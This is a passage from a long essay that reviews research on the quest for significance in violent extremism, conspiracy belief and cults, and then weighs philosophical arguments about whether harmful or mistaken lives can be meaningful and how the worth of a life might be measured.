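The theory doesn't imply that humiliated people are generally dangerous. Jasko and colleagues describe a study in which people who were unsure whether a peace movement accepted them gave it more money than people who were sure. *Why People Enter and Embrace Violent Groups* points out that most people with radical ideas never engage in terrorism, and that many terrorists are not fully radicalized. It also reports that attending religious services predicts support for suicide attacks better than religious devotion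 does, which suggests the company people keep may matter more than how firmly they believe.

One difficulty with the theory is that nearly everyone has been humiliated, feared rejection or dreamed of being a hero. A biographer would almost certainly find one of these three triggers in a terrorist's past, but would probably find one in his brother's past too. So the theory needs tests that compare people who became violent with people who didn't.

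### Are violent extremists short of significance?

Jasko and colleagues made such a comparison using a database of 1,496 people who had radicalized in the United States, mostly on the far left, on the far right or as Islamists. About 62 percent had done something violent, such as murder or armed robbery. The others had engaged only in nonviolent activity, such as money laundering or tax fraud in support of their cause.

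The researchers combined unemployment, an irregular work history and low social class into an index of economic failure from 0 to 1. The odds of violence were 4.32 times as high at the top of the index as at the bottom. For someone with no recorded trouble in relationships, this means a rise in the probability of violence from about 48 percent to about 80 percent. The odds ratio fell to 2.81 after the researchers controlled for age, education, radical friends and several other factors. With the same controls, people who had trouble with both romantic and other relationships had 3.45 times the odds of violence of people who had trouble with neither.

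The network mattered too. The odds of violence were less than half as high for people whose radical friends were nonviolent as for people whose friends were violent extremists. Having radical relatives made no clear difference. This fits the theory, but someone who already wants to use violence may also choose violent friends.

The main weakness of the study is missing information. The researchers relied on court documents, newspapers and other published sources, which didn't mention employment in 57 percent of cases or romantic troubles in 76 percent. They estimated the missing values from the other information about each person. The pattern stayed the same when they instead assumed that troubles the sources didn't mention hadn't happened. But journalists probably look harder for a murderer's failed relationships than for a tax evader's, and that alone could produce the pattern. The result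 also held among people whose sources included at least some information of this kind, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

Nobody asked these people how significant they felt, either. An unemployed man may feel insignificant, or he may have more free time and less to lose. Everyone in the database was already an extremist, so the study is evidence about why some extremists become violent, not about why people become extremists.

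Another way to test the theory is to follow changes in people's lives. *Life events and change in support for political violence* reports a 2023 survey that included 1,105 Americans who approved of an extremist organization. Those who had lost a job or had their hours cut did not clearly differ from the others in how their views had changed. This suggests that losing a job, one of the standard examples of lost significance, doesn't reliably make people more extreme. It doesn't contradict Jasko and colleagues, because approving of violence is very different from committing it.

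*Racial Nostalgia Predicts Increases in Prejudice, Anger, and Fear Toward Latinx Immigrants*, which studied two samples of White participants, links racial nostalgia to collective action for white nationalism through a perceived loss of meaning in life. A perceived loss of meaning is closer to felt meaning than unemployment is, but white nationalists also tell White people that they have lost something, so the ideology could produce the sense of loss as well as draw support from it.

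### Lacking significance and craving it

Two 2024 meta-analyses suggest that it matters how researchers measure the need. *Significance Quest* (Da Silva, Trottier and colleagues, 2024) combined 42 studies and found that violent extremism was strongly associated with the quest for significance, moderately with narrative and network, and only weakly with need. The weak association fits poorly with the theory, which treats need as the start of the process.

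*Basic Psychological Needs and Extremism* (Wood and Hales, 2024) covered a wider range of needs, including belonging, self-esteem, respect and meaning. Across 75 samples with 30,082 people, the average correlation between these needs and extremism was 0.02, which is close to zero. But that average combined two opposite results. People who felt their needs were more satisfied tended to be less extreme (a correlation of −0.09), while people who had a stronger desire for these things tended to be more extreme (0.21). Squaring these correlations shows that satisfaction accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation in extremism, and desire for about 4 percent.

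There is better evidence that extremists crave things like significance than that they lack them. The two are easily confused, but a successful politician may have far more recognition than most people and still crave more. Steger and colleagues distinguished the presence of meaning from the search for it for much the same reason. The craving may also come after the commitment, since a movement that celebrates martyrs can teach its members to want glory.

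These modest averages may not apply everywhere. Wood and Hales estimate that the correlation with desire could be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.59 in a new population. Only 30 of their 248 correlations came from samples of extremists, and only two concerned behavior. Most of the evidence comes from people who have never joined a violent group answering questions about violence.

Obaidi and Kunst (2025) still treat the need for significance as a core driver of violent extremism. The largest recent comparison of risk factors, *An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, 2026), doesn't settle whether it is, because loss of significance wasn't among the twelve factors it tested. Those were the factors that an earlier review had most strongly linked to willingness to use violence for a cause. In data from 10,407 people in 40 countries, three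 of them still consistently predicted that willingness when all twelve were analyzed together: finding moral excuses for violence, "obsessive passion" and a sense that one's group suffers discrimination.

Obsessive passion is a rigid commitment in which the cause controls the person, and it sounds much like the second step of Kruglanski's theory. Discrimination is an obvious way to lose significance. These results are therefore consistent with the theory, but they would fit several others about as well. Bélanger and colleagues surveyed everyone only once, so they can't tell whether obsession leads to violent intentions or grows along with them. They found the same link with obsessive passion among 80 jailed jihadists in Spain, but the link with discrimination was weaker and less certain there.

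### Hatred and authority

None of this shows that extreme commitments make life feel more meaningful once people have them. *Hate and meaning in life* (Elnakouri, Hubley and McGregor, 2022) comes closer, with experimental evidence from two studies in which a total of 847 people described something they hated or merely disliked. Describing hatred made people feel more eager, determined and enthusiastic, but only when its target was collective, such as an institution or a group (landlords in general, for example, rather than one's own landlord). The researchers link these feelings to a sense of purpose and conclude that collective hate "spurs meaning in life".

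In an interview with PsyPost, Elnakouri cautioned that people who thought of a collective target may already have differed from people who thought of an individual, which could explain the difference between the two kinds of hatred. He also said it would be interesting to know whether hate gives people a more lasting sense of meaning than love does.

The study's targets included "societal phenomena", a category broad enough to cover racism or poverty. Metz thinks hating such things can add real meaning to a life. So the study shows that opposing something larger than one person can make life feel meaningful, but not that *malicious* hatred does. It also measured what people felt just after describing their hatred, and they may feel differently after ten years of it.

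Psychologists have also studied a more lasting outlook, right-wing authoritarianism, which is a tendency to submit to established authorities, value convention and favor harsh treatment of people who defy either. According to *Exposure to authoritarian values leads to lower positive affect, higher negative affect*, people who score higher on it report more meaning in life, and differences in personality, cognitive ability, religion and politics don't fully explain the link. Womick and colleagues found in 2019 that authoritarians were also slightly more satisfied with their lives, and that their greater sense of meaning accounted for this.

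Unlike authoritarians, people who score high on social dominance orientation, a preference for some groups to rank above others, report no more meaning in life than other people do. Perhaps authoritarianism makes life feel more meaningful because it provides clear rules and a settled place in the world, which a preference for hierarchy alone doesn't.

These correlations could arise because people who already find life meaningful are more content with existing authorities. The experiment that exposed people to such values helps address this possibility, because it changed what people encountered instead of comparing people who had chosen different values. Exposure raised reported meaning but worsened people's moods, so cheerfulness can't explain the increase.

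But encountering authoritarian values for a few minutes differs from living by them for years, and most people who score high on authoritarianism are not extremists. A strict churchgoer who favors harsh criminal sentences may score high, and some of the meaning he reports probably comes from his church and his family.

### Conspiracy belief

A person who believes that powerful people secretly control events has an explanation for nearly everything and an enemy to oppose. That seems likely to make life feel more meaningful, and some studies have found that believers report more meaning than other people. Albath, Greifeneder and colleagues (2024), in *Does Lower Psychological Need Satisfaction Foster Conspiracy Belief?*, mention such findings and the suggestion that believers gain a purpose by acting together.

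Their own study suggests the opposite. They used four yearly waves of a survey of New Zealand adults, with 55,269 respondents between 2019 and 2023. They measured meaning with two statements from Steger and colleagues' presence scale, and conspiracy belief by asking people how far they agreed that the "official version of major world events given by authorities often hides the truth".

Albath and colleagues separated each person's usual levels of meaning and belief from her departures from those levels. They could then test whether a person who believes more than she usually does one year reports more meaning than she usually does the next. The table gives the results for meaning and three other psychological needs. The figures are standardized, and psychologists count 0.03 as a small effect in a study of this kind.

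| | Compared with other people, believers report | Change in belief a year after a rise in this need's satisfaction | Change in this need's satisfaction a year after a rise in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning in life | Slightly less | 0.02 | None detected |
| Control | Less | −0.04 | −0.05 |
| Belonging | Less | −0.01 | None detected |
| Self-esteem | Less | None detected | None detected |

People who believed conspiracy theories reported slightly less meaning than other people on average, but when a person's belief grew, this didn't raise or lower their sense of meaning a year later. Of the four outcomes, the only one that changed later was sense of control, which fell slightly. Belief also rose a little after people reported more meaning, which goes against the idea that people turn to conspiracy theories because they lack it. This effect is so small that a smaller study would probably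 have missed it, so we shouldn't build a theory on it.

The study has three limits. A reporter who had exposed a government cover-up might agree with the statement about official versions without believing any conspiracy theory. Yearly surveys could miss a rise in meaning that faded within a few months. And if someone became a believer in 2015 and had felt ever since that her life was more meaningful, the year-to-year comparison wouldn't detect the gain, because the method would count it as part of her usual level.

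Averages could also conceal differences among believers, some of whom may have found friends and a cause while others are isolated and frightened. In *Examining the degree to which paranormal belief and conspiracy endorsement influence meaning*, Dagnall, Denovan and Drinkwater (2025) criticize earlier research for treating believers as alike. They divided 647 people into subgroups by their beliefs and by traits related to schizophrenia, and examined whether creativity and self-esteem help explain the link between belief and meaning. If so, some believers may report more meaning because they are imaginative or confident, and might have reported as much without the conspiracy theories.

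The evidence about loneliness is similarly mixed. In *Owners of a conspiratorial heart?*, Bertlich, Bräscher and colleagues (2025) followed two groups of about 1,500 people each during the pandemic. Lonelier people were more likely to believe conspiracy theories, but neither loneliness nor belief predicted later changes in the other. *Loneliness trajectories over three decades are associated with conspiracist worldviews in midlife* covers a much longer period, and its findings suggest that loneliness might affect belief too slowly for a study limited to the pandemic to detect. However, something else in a person's childhood could lead to both loneliness and conspiracist belief.

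### Inside a cult and after leaving

A cult member who adds to his guru's collection of Rolls-Royces would be the clearest case of a worthless commitment that feels deeply meaningful, if we could trust what he reports. *Are psychologists aware of group psychological abuse?* (2026) warns that members of abusive groups may appear well-adjusted because they are under strong pressure to conform and make a good impression. So if he rates his life as very meaningful, he might feel that it is, or he might only believe that a loyal follower should say so. Researchers could learn more by questioning people anonymously before they join, while they are members and after they leave.

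Much of the evidence comes from people who have left such groups, many of whom report anxiety, depression, trouble with relationships or symptoms of trauma. For *Living Between Two Different Worlds*, Björkmark, Nynäs and Koskinen (2021) interviewed 18 people who had left strict religious communities in Finland. The interviewees described fear, guilt, sorrow and a sense of loss that could amount to existential suffering. Former members in *Being in-between* said that antidepressants and anti-anxiety drugs had only partly helped and health services had not acknowledged their religious and existential concerns.

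Some of the people who suffer after leaving a group probably felt that their lives were meaningful until they left, since people don't usually grieve for something that gave them nothing. But years of abuse could cause the same suffering, and someone may leave *because* her life in the group has stopped feeling meaningful. Former members also look back with new beliefs. A woman who now thinks her guru was a fraud may remember her years with him as empty, although at the time she would have called them the best of her life.

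Former members are also an unrepresentative sample of everyone who has joined. Contented members are more likely to stay, and people who left easily may have little reason to look for a therapist or support group, where researchers might find them. Interviews with 18 people can show what leaving is like for some, but not how common those experiences are.

People who leave such groups usually lose relationships as well as beliefs. *Grieving the Living* describes the "social death" of former Jehovah's Witnesses, whose relatives and friends may cut off contact with them. Forming new relationships seems to help them recover. Several people in *Being in-between* said that meeting other former members had helped them, and one considered that support at least as important as the trauma therapy that had saved their life. If life feels empty to former members because they have lost friends and family,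 those relationships may have supplied much of the meaning they felt in the group, and more than the doctrine did. Cults would then be less unusual as sources of meaning, because close relationships raise reported meaning almost everywhere.

The best evidence on what can replace a violent commitment concerns the Tamil Tigers, a separatist army that Sri Lanka's government defeated in 2009. *Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Chernikova and colleagues, 2017) examined rehabilitation programs for captured members. Programs that gave detainees lasting ways to earn personal significance reduced their extremism after a year. According to a summary by the McCain Institute, the programs included education, job training, and psychological and social support. Detainees later reported feeling less insignificant, and this change was associated with lower support for extremism and less nostalgia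 for their time in the organization.

Detainees have an obvious reason to tell their captors that they are no longer extremists. Webber and colleagues also found that people who had been through rehabilitation were less extreme after their release than comparable people in the community, which is harder to explain as an effort to get out. But former fighters may reasonably suspect that they are still being watched at home, and this could affect their answers.

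Even if we take the answers at face value, they don't show how meaningful the detainees' lives had felt while they were fighting. The study began after they had lost a war and been detained, when almost any decent treatment might have made them feel less insignificant. Members of the research team wrote in HuffPost that militants resist deradicalization more strongly if violence gave them greater significance than moderate life now offers. A job as an electrician, for example, may not give enough significance to a man who once thought he was liberating his people.

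## Can a harmful or deluded life be meaningful?

A former fighter who finds electrical work empty may be right or wrong that his old cause mattered more. Wolf thinks people can be wrong about such things, and two of her examples involve cults. In one, an impressionable teenager becomes infatuated with a cult and signs his trust fund over to it. He loses his financial security and the chance to help people who need or deserve the money more. In the other, a cult member thinks that obeying her leader and increasing his power are worthwhile goals. She may feel fulfilled, but Wolf says she is mistaken if she thinks this makes her life meaningful.

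According to Wolf, love can mislead a person in two ways. Someone may love a worthy thing without knowing what is good for it, as when a parent spoils a child or a gardener overwaters plants. Or someone may give a thing more than it deserves. The teenager probably knows that money is good for the cult, but he is wrong to think the cult deserves it.

Wolf adds that people sometimes "wake up" and decide that something they pursued with enthusiasm was empty. A subjectivist could say that the cult gave the member's life meaning until she woke up, but she would probably say that she had been wrong all along. Her change of mind doesn't prove that her later opinion is right, though. Tolstoy, for example, went through a period when he could see no value in his own novels, and few of his readers have agreed.

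### Four people

Cults can go wrong in several ways at once. Collecting cars for a guru is trivial, the belief that he can cure cancer is false, and a plan to cheat elderly widows is harmful. These errors are easier to consider one at a time, along with the separate case of someone who tries to do something worthwhile and fails.

The man who copies out *War and Peace* by hand has a trivial project, but he needn't have any false beliefs about it, and he harms nobody.

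Smuts describes a healer who is wrongly convinced that leeches cure disease. She devotes her life to growing them and applying them to the sick. She wants to help, but she does a great deal of harm.

In *Immorality and the Meaning of Life*, Landau (2011) describes Frank, a man with a harmful aim, adapted from an example by the philosopher John Kekes. Frank is a drunkard with no direction until he joins the SS. He then has an ideal, a purpose and a sense of his own worth, and he helps to murder many people.

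Claus von Stauffenberg, whose plot to kill Hitler failed, attempted something worthwhile.

We can tell these cases apart by asking what would have to be different for each life to go well. If leeches cured disease, the healer's life would be very good. If the bomb had killed Hitler, Stauffenberg might have shortened the war. The copyist's work would be useful if books were scarce. But if the Third Reich had lasted a thousand years, as Frank hoped, his life would have been no better, and probably worse.

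### Is Frank's life meaningful?

Several philosophers have held views on which a harmful life can be meaningful. Landau points out that some of them require more than a favorable attitude. A. J. Ayer thought meaning depended partly on a person's standing in society and influence on history, and tyrants often have a great deal of both. Paul Edwards required goals or attachments that aren't shallow, and accepted that a convinced Nazi could have them. Kekes thinks dedicated mass murderers show that immoral lives can be meaningful. On these views, a murderer can have a meaningful life just as he can have good taste in music. We can still condemn Frank and wish he had stayed a drunkard.

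Landau disagrees, for roughly these reasons:

1. A life is meaningful only if its overall value passes a certain threshold.
2. Extreme cruelty greatly lowers the overall value of a life.
3. So a life as cruel as Frank's falls below the threshold, whatever else it contains.

To support the first premise, Landau describes people who think their lives have lost their meaning, such as an activist who no longer believes in his cause and parents whose child has died. They all think they have lost something of great value. This is good evidence that a meaningful life needs some value, but not that moral value counts toward the same total, since the parents aren't worried about how moral their lives have been. Landau also points out that we admire Gandhi and disrespect blackmailers, but Kekes could say that we are judging their characters or conduct, not how meaningful their lives are.

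Landau has a stronger reply to Kekes in particular. Kekes also says that a life can't be meaningful if its goals are destructive or if worthless activities dominate it, which seems to exclude Frank's life.

A moral threshold allows a life to include lesser wrongs and still be meaningful. Gauguin left his wife and five children with nothing to live on, and people disagree about whether his life was meaningful. Landau thinks even Gauguin's admirers would not call a painter's life meaningful if he had committed murders for inspiration or sold his children into slavery to pay for his work. Wolf also allows for some conflict between meaning and morality. A woman whose relationship with her daughter gives her life meaning might reasonably struggle over whether to break the law to save her daughter's life, but she should find it much easier to decide whether to break the law to get her daughter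 into an elite private school.

### Below zero

"Meaningless" still seems the wrong word for Frank's life. Landau compares Hitler with Bill, a sixty-five-year-old beach bum who has spent his life drinking beer, looking for casual sex and reading gossip columns. Bill has done no good and not much harm. If meaning couldn't fall below zero, he and Hitler would both score zero. Landau thinks giving them the same score is like failing to distinguish villains from ordinary people who merely aren't heroes, so he allows negative scores.

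Metz calls the negative counterpart of meaning "anti-matter", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Campbell and Nyholm (2015) call it "anti-meaning" in *Anti-Meaning and Why It Matters*. Anti-meaning lowers the meaning of a life, below zero if there is enough of it, while a trivial pursuit adds none. Nyholm's examples in *Meaning, Anti-Meaning, and the Knowledge of Death* include someone who comes to believe a crazy conspiracy theory and storms the capital of a democracy, leaving several people dead, and someone who creates a technology that does much more harm than good. The inventor may have meant well, so anti-meaning doesn't always require malice, and the healer's life may contain some too.

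The definition of anti-meaning depends on the definition of meaning, and Campbell and Nyholm sketch four theories of anti-meaning to match four leading theories of meaning. If meaning comes from causing good, anti-meaning presumably comes from causing harm. If meaning comes from loving what one does, as a subjectivist might think, anti-meaning would naturally come from loathing it. A nurse who detests her job would then have anti-meaning in her life, but Frank would have none. So extending the scale of meaning below zero doesn't by itself give the verdict Landau wants, because the scale also has to measure worth.

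It is also unclear how much cruelty subtracts from a life's meaning. Suppose a surgeon saves a hundred patients and murders one. If the murder scored zero, his life would be just as meaningful as before, which is hard to believe. If it canceled only one of the rescues, he would still have ninety-nine to his credit, which seems far too generous. Landau says only that good and bad behavior can balance each other to a degree, and Nyholm and Campbell, in *Meaning and Anti-Meaning in Life*, describe the literature on anti-meaning as limited.

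Hauskeller (2016) explains the idea by saying that if a meaningless life is bad, an anti-meaningful one is even worse. Frank's life is obviously worse for his victims. But most philosophers think of meaning as something good in a person's own life, so anti-meaning should be something bad in Frank's, even though he never notices it. Joining the SS might raise his total on the presence scale from 8 to 33 while the meaning of his life fell from about zero to far below zero. The scale can't record negative meaning, since even its lowest total indicates only that a person feels no meaning.

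### Meaningful and terrible

We can also distinguish Hitler from Bill without negative numbers if some kinds of meaning can be neutral or even undesirable, a view the Stanford Encyclopedia attributes to T. J. Mawson and Joshua Thomas. On this view, a tyrant's life could be both full of meaning and terrible. In *Comment*, his response to Wolf's lectures, Adams (2010) mentions the possibility that Hitler's life had an objectively bad meaning, but sets it aside.

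This view fits some of what we say. We naturally say that Hitler's life had enormous significance, and few people would add that the significance was good. The disagreement is partly about words, since both sides can agree about everything Hitler did and how terrible it was. But a mother who hopes her daughter will have a meaningful life isn't hoping for a life like his, and on this view she would have to specify which kind of meaning she wanted. Most participants in Prinzing and colleagues' experiments also declined to call the lives of serious wrongdoers meaningful. The negative scale therefore seems closer to what people usually want when they want meaning, though that doesn't make the other use of the word incorrect.

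### Real friends and useful mistakes

A worthless commitment needn't make the whole life worthless. Landau thinks a single great love can lift a life over his threshold even if the rest of it is undistinguished. The cult member who obeys her leader might also nurse a friend in the cult through a long illness. Wolf could agree that this adds meaning to her life, because the friend is worthy of love even if the leader isn't.

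Friendships in a cult may depend on belief. If a member nursed a friend who would stop speaking to her as soon as she doubted the leader, she may be wrong about how much the friend cares for her. But the nursing did some good, and Wolf's theory does not require the friend to love her back.

False beliefs can also lead to good work. Edwin Chadwick, a Victorian reformer, wrongly thought that foul smells caused disease. This belief led him to campaign for better drainage, which helped save a great many lives. It also led him to have London's sewers flushed into the Thames, from which many people got their drinking water, and this probably spread cholera. To judge whether the belief made his life more or less meaningful, we have to know what he did because of it, not only that it was false.

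In *Meaning and Mistakes in Philosophy and Life*, Murphy (2021) thinks that a scientist who devotes her life to a mistake can take comfort in having still contributed to scientific progress. He doubts that philosophers have this consolation. He may be too pessimistic, since other philosophers have learned a good deal by arguing with Richard Taylor's early view of Sisyphus, which Taylor himself abandoned.

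Murphy finds another consolation in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*, which suggests that there may be dignity in making one's own mistakes. The butler spent his best years serving a lord who worked to appease Nazi Germany, and he regrets that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. Wolf's cult member may be in the same position, because she let her leader decide what was worth doing. Chadwick at least chose his own cause, which may make his errors more dignified, although it didn't reduce the harm from unsafe drinking water.

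### The failed plot

Adams accepts that success can add meaning to a life. For example, an author's life may mean more if she finishes her big book before she dies. But he thinks a project that fails can still give a life meaning of the greatest value. He asks us to suppose that on the night of July 20, 1944, Stauffenberg was so depressed that he thought his life was meaningless. Adams finds it very implausible that this would have made his life meaningless. He adds that Stauffenberg could have felt awful about Germany's future and still found some consolation in having done what he could.

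Other people's intuitions count against this. *Is the desire for a meaningful life a selfless desire?* observes that the especially meaningless lives we think of are typically those that had no effect on the world, and it gives abject failure as one cause. But Stauffenberg's failure wasn't abject, because the plot showed the world that some Germans had stood up to Hitler's crimes. According to Adams, the conspirators wanted to show this, and thought it made the attempt worthwhile even if it couldn't succeed.

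A harder case would be a plotter whom the police secretly killed before he could act, and whose papers they burned. He might have been as brave as Stauffenberg and loved his country as much, but he would have shown nobody anything. Adams most admires how Stauffenberg responded to the values at stake in his situation, and the unknown plotter responded to them too. So Adams has reason to say that this man's life was also very meaningful. Someone who thinks meaning depends on results will find that harder to accept.

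Stauffenberg was not blameless either, since he had served in Nazi wars of aggression and the plot led to hundreds of deaths. Adams thinks a life can include guilt and still have a very positive meaning as a whole, because the guilt can be part of a story of atonement. The conspirators seem to have acted partly because they felt they had been too slow to oppose the evil.

### The verdicts

The table applies four theories to the four people. Smuts himself discusses the healer, but several other entries are inferences from what each theory requires.

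| | Subjectivism | Wolf | Metz | Smuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The copyist | Meaningful, since he loves copying | No meaning from copying, which isn't worth the time he gives it | Little or none, since copying takes little thought and supports nothing fundamental | Little or none, since it does almost no good |
| The healer | Meaningful if caring is enough, but perhaps not if she must achieve her goal | Doubtful, since she loves something worthy but doesn't help it | Perhaps a little for her aim, but less than if her treatment worked | Meaningless, since the harm probably outweighs her good intentions |
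| Frank | Meaningful | No meaning from his work for the SS | Below zero, since he attacks the conditions of other people's lives | Below zero, since he causes terrible harm |
| Stauffenberg | Meaningful if caring is enough, but less clearly so if he must succeed or feel fulfilled | Meaningful, if attitudes other than fulfillment can count | Meaningful, though success would have added more | Depends on what the plot caused and how much its moral worth counts |

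Frank's life rates well for meaning only on subjectivism. If fulfillment is what matters, his life may even be more meaningful than Stauffenberg's, since Frank was content and Stauffenberg probably died in great sadness. Subjectivists can accept this and still condemn Frank morally, but it is one of the less attractive results of their view.

The healer is harder to judge, partly because it seems to matter whether she could have known better. A healer in 1750 had few ways to find out that leeches didn't work, while one in 1950 could have looked it up, so we would blame the later healer more. On Smuts's account, her carelessness might lower the moral worth of what she did, but if both women harmed the same number of patients, that harm would count equally against the meaning of their lives. To discover the harm, each would have to compare her patients with similar patients who had never had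 leeches, because she couldn't detect it from how meaningful her work felt.

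## Could anything other than self-report measure worth?

Some mistakes are even better hidden than the healer's. Imagine two women who each spend thirty years paying for a distant village clinic that they never visit. One clinic treats thousands of children, but the other doesn't exist, and the man who cashes the checks writes the thank-you letters himself. His letters happen to match the real ones word for word. Both women read them with the same pride, and both die without learning more. They would have given the same answers to any question a psychologist asked.

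Wolf makes a simpler comparison to challenge the view that only fulfillment matters. She asks us to consider lives that are equally fulfilling but draw their fulfillment from very different things, and doubts that we will find them equally good. If we make the lives match in every mental state, and not only in fulfillment, we get an argument about measurement:

1. Two people can be alike in every mental state although what they do differs in worth.
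2. What a person reports depends on her mental states.
3. So two such people would give the same answers to the same questions.
4. Any method of scoring gives the same score to the same answers.
5. So no method of scoring answers can always distinguish lives that differ in worth.

A person's answers depend only on what is in her mind, and her score depends only on her answers. The two women's minds are identical, so they get the same score whatever questions and scoring rule the psychologist chooses.

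Subjectivists will reject the first premise, because they don't think meaning depends on any worth beyond a person's attitudes. Others may object that the women don't match, since some philosophers count knowledge as a mental state and only one of the women knows that her clinic treats children. But both would say they know, so this difference can't help the psychologist. The premise also fails for a few pursuits that are entirely mental. If two prisoners work out a proof in their heads, thought for thought, either both proofs are valid or neither is. This exception doesn't defeat the argument, which needs only one pair of lives that match and still differ in worth.

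The second premise needs a small qualification. King and Hicks cite evidence that even a questionnaire's font size can affect scores, but both women could fill in the same form. Reports also depend on the outside world, since real clinics usually produce different letters than fake ones do. But the world affects a person's answers through her beliefs and feelings, so it can't lead two people with the same beliefs and feelings to answer differently.

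The argument applies to every possible question, including "What do you do all day?" The answers would distinguish the crossword lover from the woman who cares for her friend, but the two donors would describe the same days, checks and letters.

However, the conclusion applies only to self-report. An auditor who visited both villages could tell the clinics apart in an afternoon. King and Hicks quote the psychologist Eric Klinger's claim that we can't infer how meaningful someone's life is just from her objective circumstances. Klinger was talking about felt meaning, and he could be right even though we also can't infer worth just from feelings.

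The word "always" in the conclusion matters too. Reports can be evidence of worth without determining it, just as tree rings are good evidence of a tree's age but don't make the tree old. Suppose that 70 of 100 volunteers are helping someone, and that 63 of those 70 say they are. If 9 of the other 30 also say so, then 63 of the 72 who say yes are right, or 88 percent, and a yes is useful evidence. If 27 of the other 30 say so, only 70 percent of those who say yes are right, the same as the share of all volunteers who are helping, so a yes adds no evidence. A yes is therefore better evidence from people who tend to find out when their work fails, as teachers usually do.

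### Facts and values

The two donors have the same values, and their projects differ in worth because one donor is wrong about a fact. If both had known all the relevant facts and still believed the same things, their projects would have been alike in every relevant way, and it is hard to see how one could have had more worth.

People can also get the facts about an activity right and still misjudge its worth. Wolf imagines someone on drugs who is fascinated by counting bathroom tiles, and who may well count them correctly. She also describes a Hollywood star's personal assistant who thinks that catering to her employer's every whim is a matter of national significance. The assistant's mistake, however, is at least partly factual, since the nation doesn't depend on her work.

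Judging worth therefore involves two kinds of question.

| Pursuit | Factual question | Evaluative question |
|---|---|---|
| Running a charity | Did it help anyone, and how much? | Was the help worth thirty years of someone's life? |
| Defending a scientific theory | Is the theory true? | Does it matter whether anyone knows? |
| Copying out *War and Peace* | Does anyone need the copy? | Is patient copying worth anything in itself? |
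| Keeping a goldfish | Is the goldfish comfortable? | How much does a goldfish's comfort matter? |

Investigators can check the factual questions, though some checks take decades. The evaluative questions are harder to settle. Wolf accepts that people can reasonably disagree about the value of cheerleading, ultimate Frisbee and analytic philosophy, and even about whole categories such as self-realization and communion with nature. The two kinds of question sometimes overlap, because calling something "help" already implies that it is good. But a researcher can count malaria cases and let others judge whether preventing them is good, though few people will dispute that it is.

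### Five alternatives

A psychologist could tell the second donor the truth about her clinic, much as the angel does for George Bailey, and then ask her again how meaningful her life is. Disclosure corrects factual mistakes but still lets the person judge her life by her own values. If her score fell from 33 to 12, that would suggest she had cared about the children and not only about feeling useful. But bad news could also lower her score by lowering her mood, so a careful researcher would compare her with people who had just received equally bad but irrelevant news. She might also refuse to believe the psychologist. Or she might take the man to court and start again, and then the study would have changed the life it was meant to measure. Disclosure also wouldn't correct evaluative mistakes. The crossword lover already knows the facts about his crosswords, and Frank knew what the SS did.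 The photo-sorting experiment that Yang reports used part of this design, but it involved a brief task rather than years of work that turned out to be useless.

Reports given years later can also reflect how things turned out. In *Reconsidering Meaning in Life* (Morioka, 2015), a collection of essays on Metz's theory with his replies, Metz discusses a woman who worked as a prostitute to pay for drugs and later became a counselor who helped others avoid that life. She could report what her years of addiction led to only after she had become a counselor.

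But people's views of the past can change for reasons unrelated to worth. King and Hicks describe a 2008 study in which depressed people reported more meaning in life after they had worked on fitting bad experiences into their life stories, though the experiences themselves hadn't changed. When a later report differs from an earlier one, we need to know why. A later report from a donor who has since read the clinic's accounts deserves more trust than one from a donor who has only become depressed. Psychologists do collect retrospective reports. King and Hicks mention, for example, that people who have nearly died often say their lives are more meaningful than before. That is evidence of how their lives feel to them, but we would also need to know what they now do differently.

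We could also ask other people about worth, as Schlegel and Hicks suggest when they imagine Joe's roommate rating his life. The roommate may know things that Joe doesn't, and is probably less biased about him. Schlegel and Hicks add that if several informants agree, we can assume they are somewhat accurate. This is reasonable for a trait like talkativeness, but people can agree about worth because they share a mistake, as most obstetricians did about Semmelweis. So it matters whom we ask. A teacher's former pupils know whether they learned to read, while her husband may only have heard about it.

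Schlegel and Hicks also propose comparing how well Joe's ratings and his informants' ratings predict outcomes such as depression. If Joe's predicted better, that would be a reason to take his view more seriously, and a good one if the subject were felt meaning. But friends who thought his work was worthless could be right even if their ratings didn't predict his mood. In 2016, Schlegel and Hicks knew of only a few studies that had used informants. The experiments with vignettes show that people are willing to rate other people's lives, but the Dutch respondents often gave the same kind of life very different ratings.

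Trained judges could instead read biographies and score them for worth. Metz's reply in Morioka's collection contains a list of factors that could serve as a scoring guide, although he offers it only as a way to compare lives. The judges would consider:

- how many of her mental powers the person used, how much, and with what sophistication
- how much effort or dedication she showed
- how far she directed those powers toward something fundamental, and whether it was fundamental to one person, a society or the whole species
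- how useful her actions turned out to be
- whether her life story showed improvement, redemption or originality

Judges could consider facts the person never knew, including what happened after her death. But they would still have to combine the scores for different factors. Suppose a man who drives food trucks during a famine gets 9 for usefulness and 3 for sophistication, while a chess theorist gets 4 and 9. With equal weights, the theorist wins by 13 to 12. If usefulness counts double, the driver wins by 21 to 17. Metz acknowledges that there is probably no fact about exactly how to weigh the factors. Close agreement between judges wouldn't solve this, because judges trained in Smuts's theory might agree just as closely on different scores. Psychologists have used a similar method to study the themes in people's accounts of their lives. A 1995 study that King and Hicks cite found that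 accounts of meaningful experiences often included a feeling of connection to oneself. Judges scoring for worth would look for something other than feelings.

Records of outcomes would have exposed the second clinic immediately. Schlegel and Hicks recommend using "life outcome data", such as a person's occupation, income, health and arrest record. They suggest that being a social worker might indicate a meaningful life. In 2016 they found little research that used outcomes this way. A job title is weak evidence, since some social workers do their jobs badly, and many of the other outcomes concern only the person being studied. In a 2019 survey that King and Hicks describe, more than 7,000 older adults rated how far the things they did were "worthwhile". Higher ratings predicted faster walking, less drinking and a lower risk of divorce over the next four years. These were benefits to the people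 who answered. To measure worth, researchers would also need to know what happened to the respondents' pupils, patients and neighbors.

Medical researchers and aid agencies routinely measure outcomes for other people, though not to find out how meaningful anyone's life is. Such records are least helpful where results are hard to count, as with poetry. They also don't establish what the results were worth. Most of us would agree that treating 4,000 sick children was worth thirty years of someone's life, but we would be adding our own judgment to the count.

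Schlegel and Hicks favor combining several kinds of evidence, because each has different faults. This works best when the sources don't share the same mistakes. If the second donor, her sister and her biographer all relied on the forged letters, their agreement would add almost nothing to the letters, and one visit to the village would be better evidence than all three people's accounts.

### "Who's to say?"

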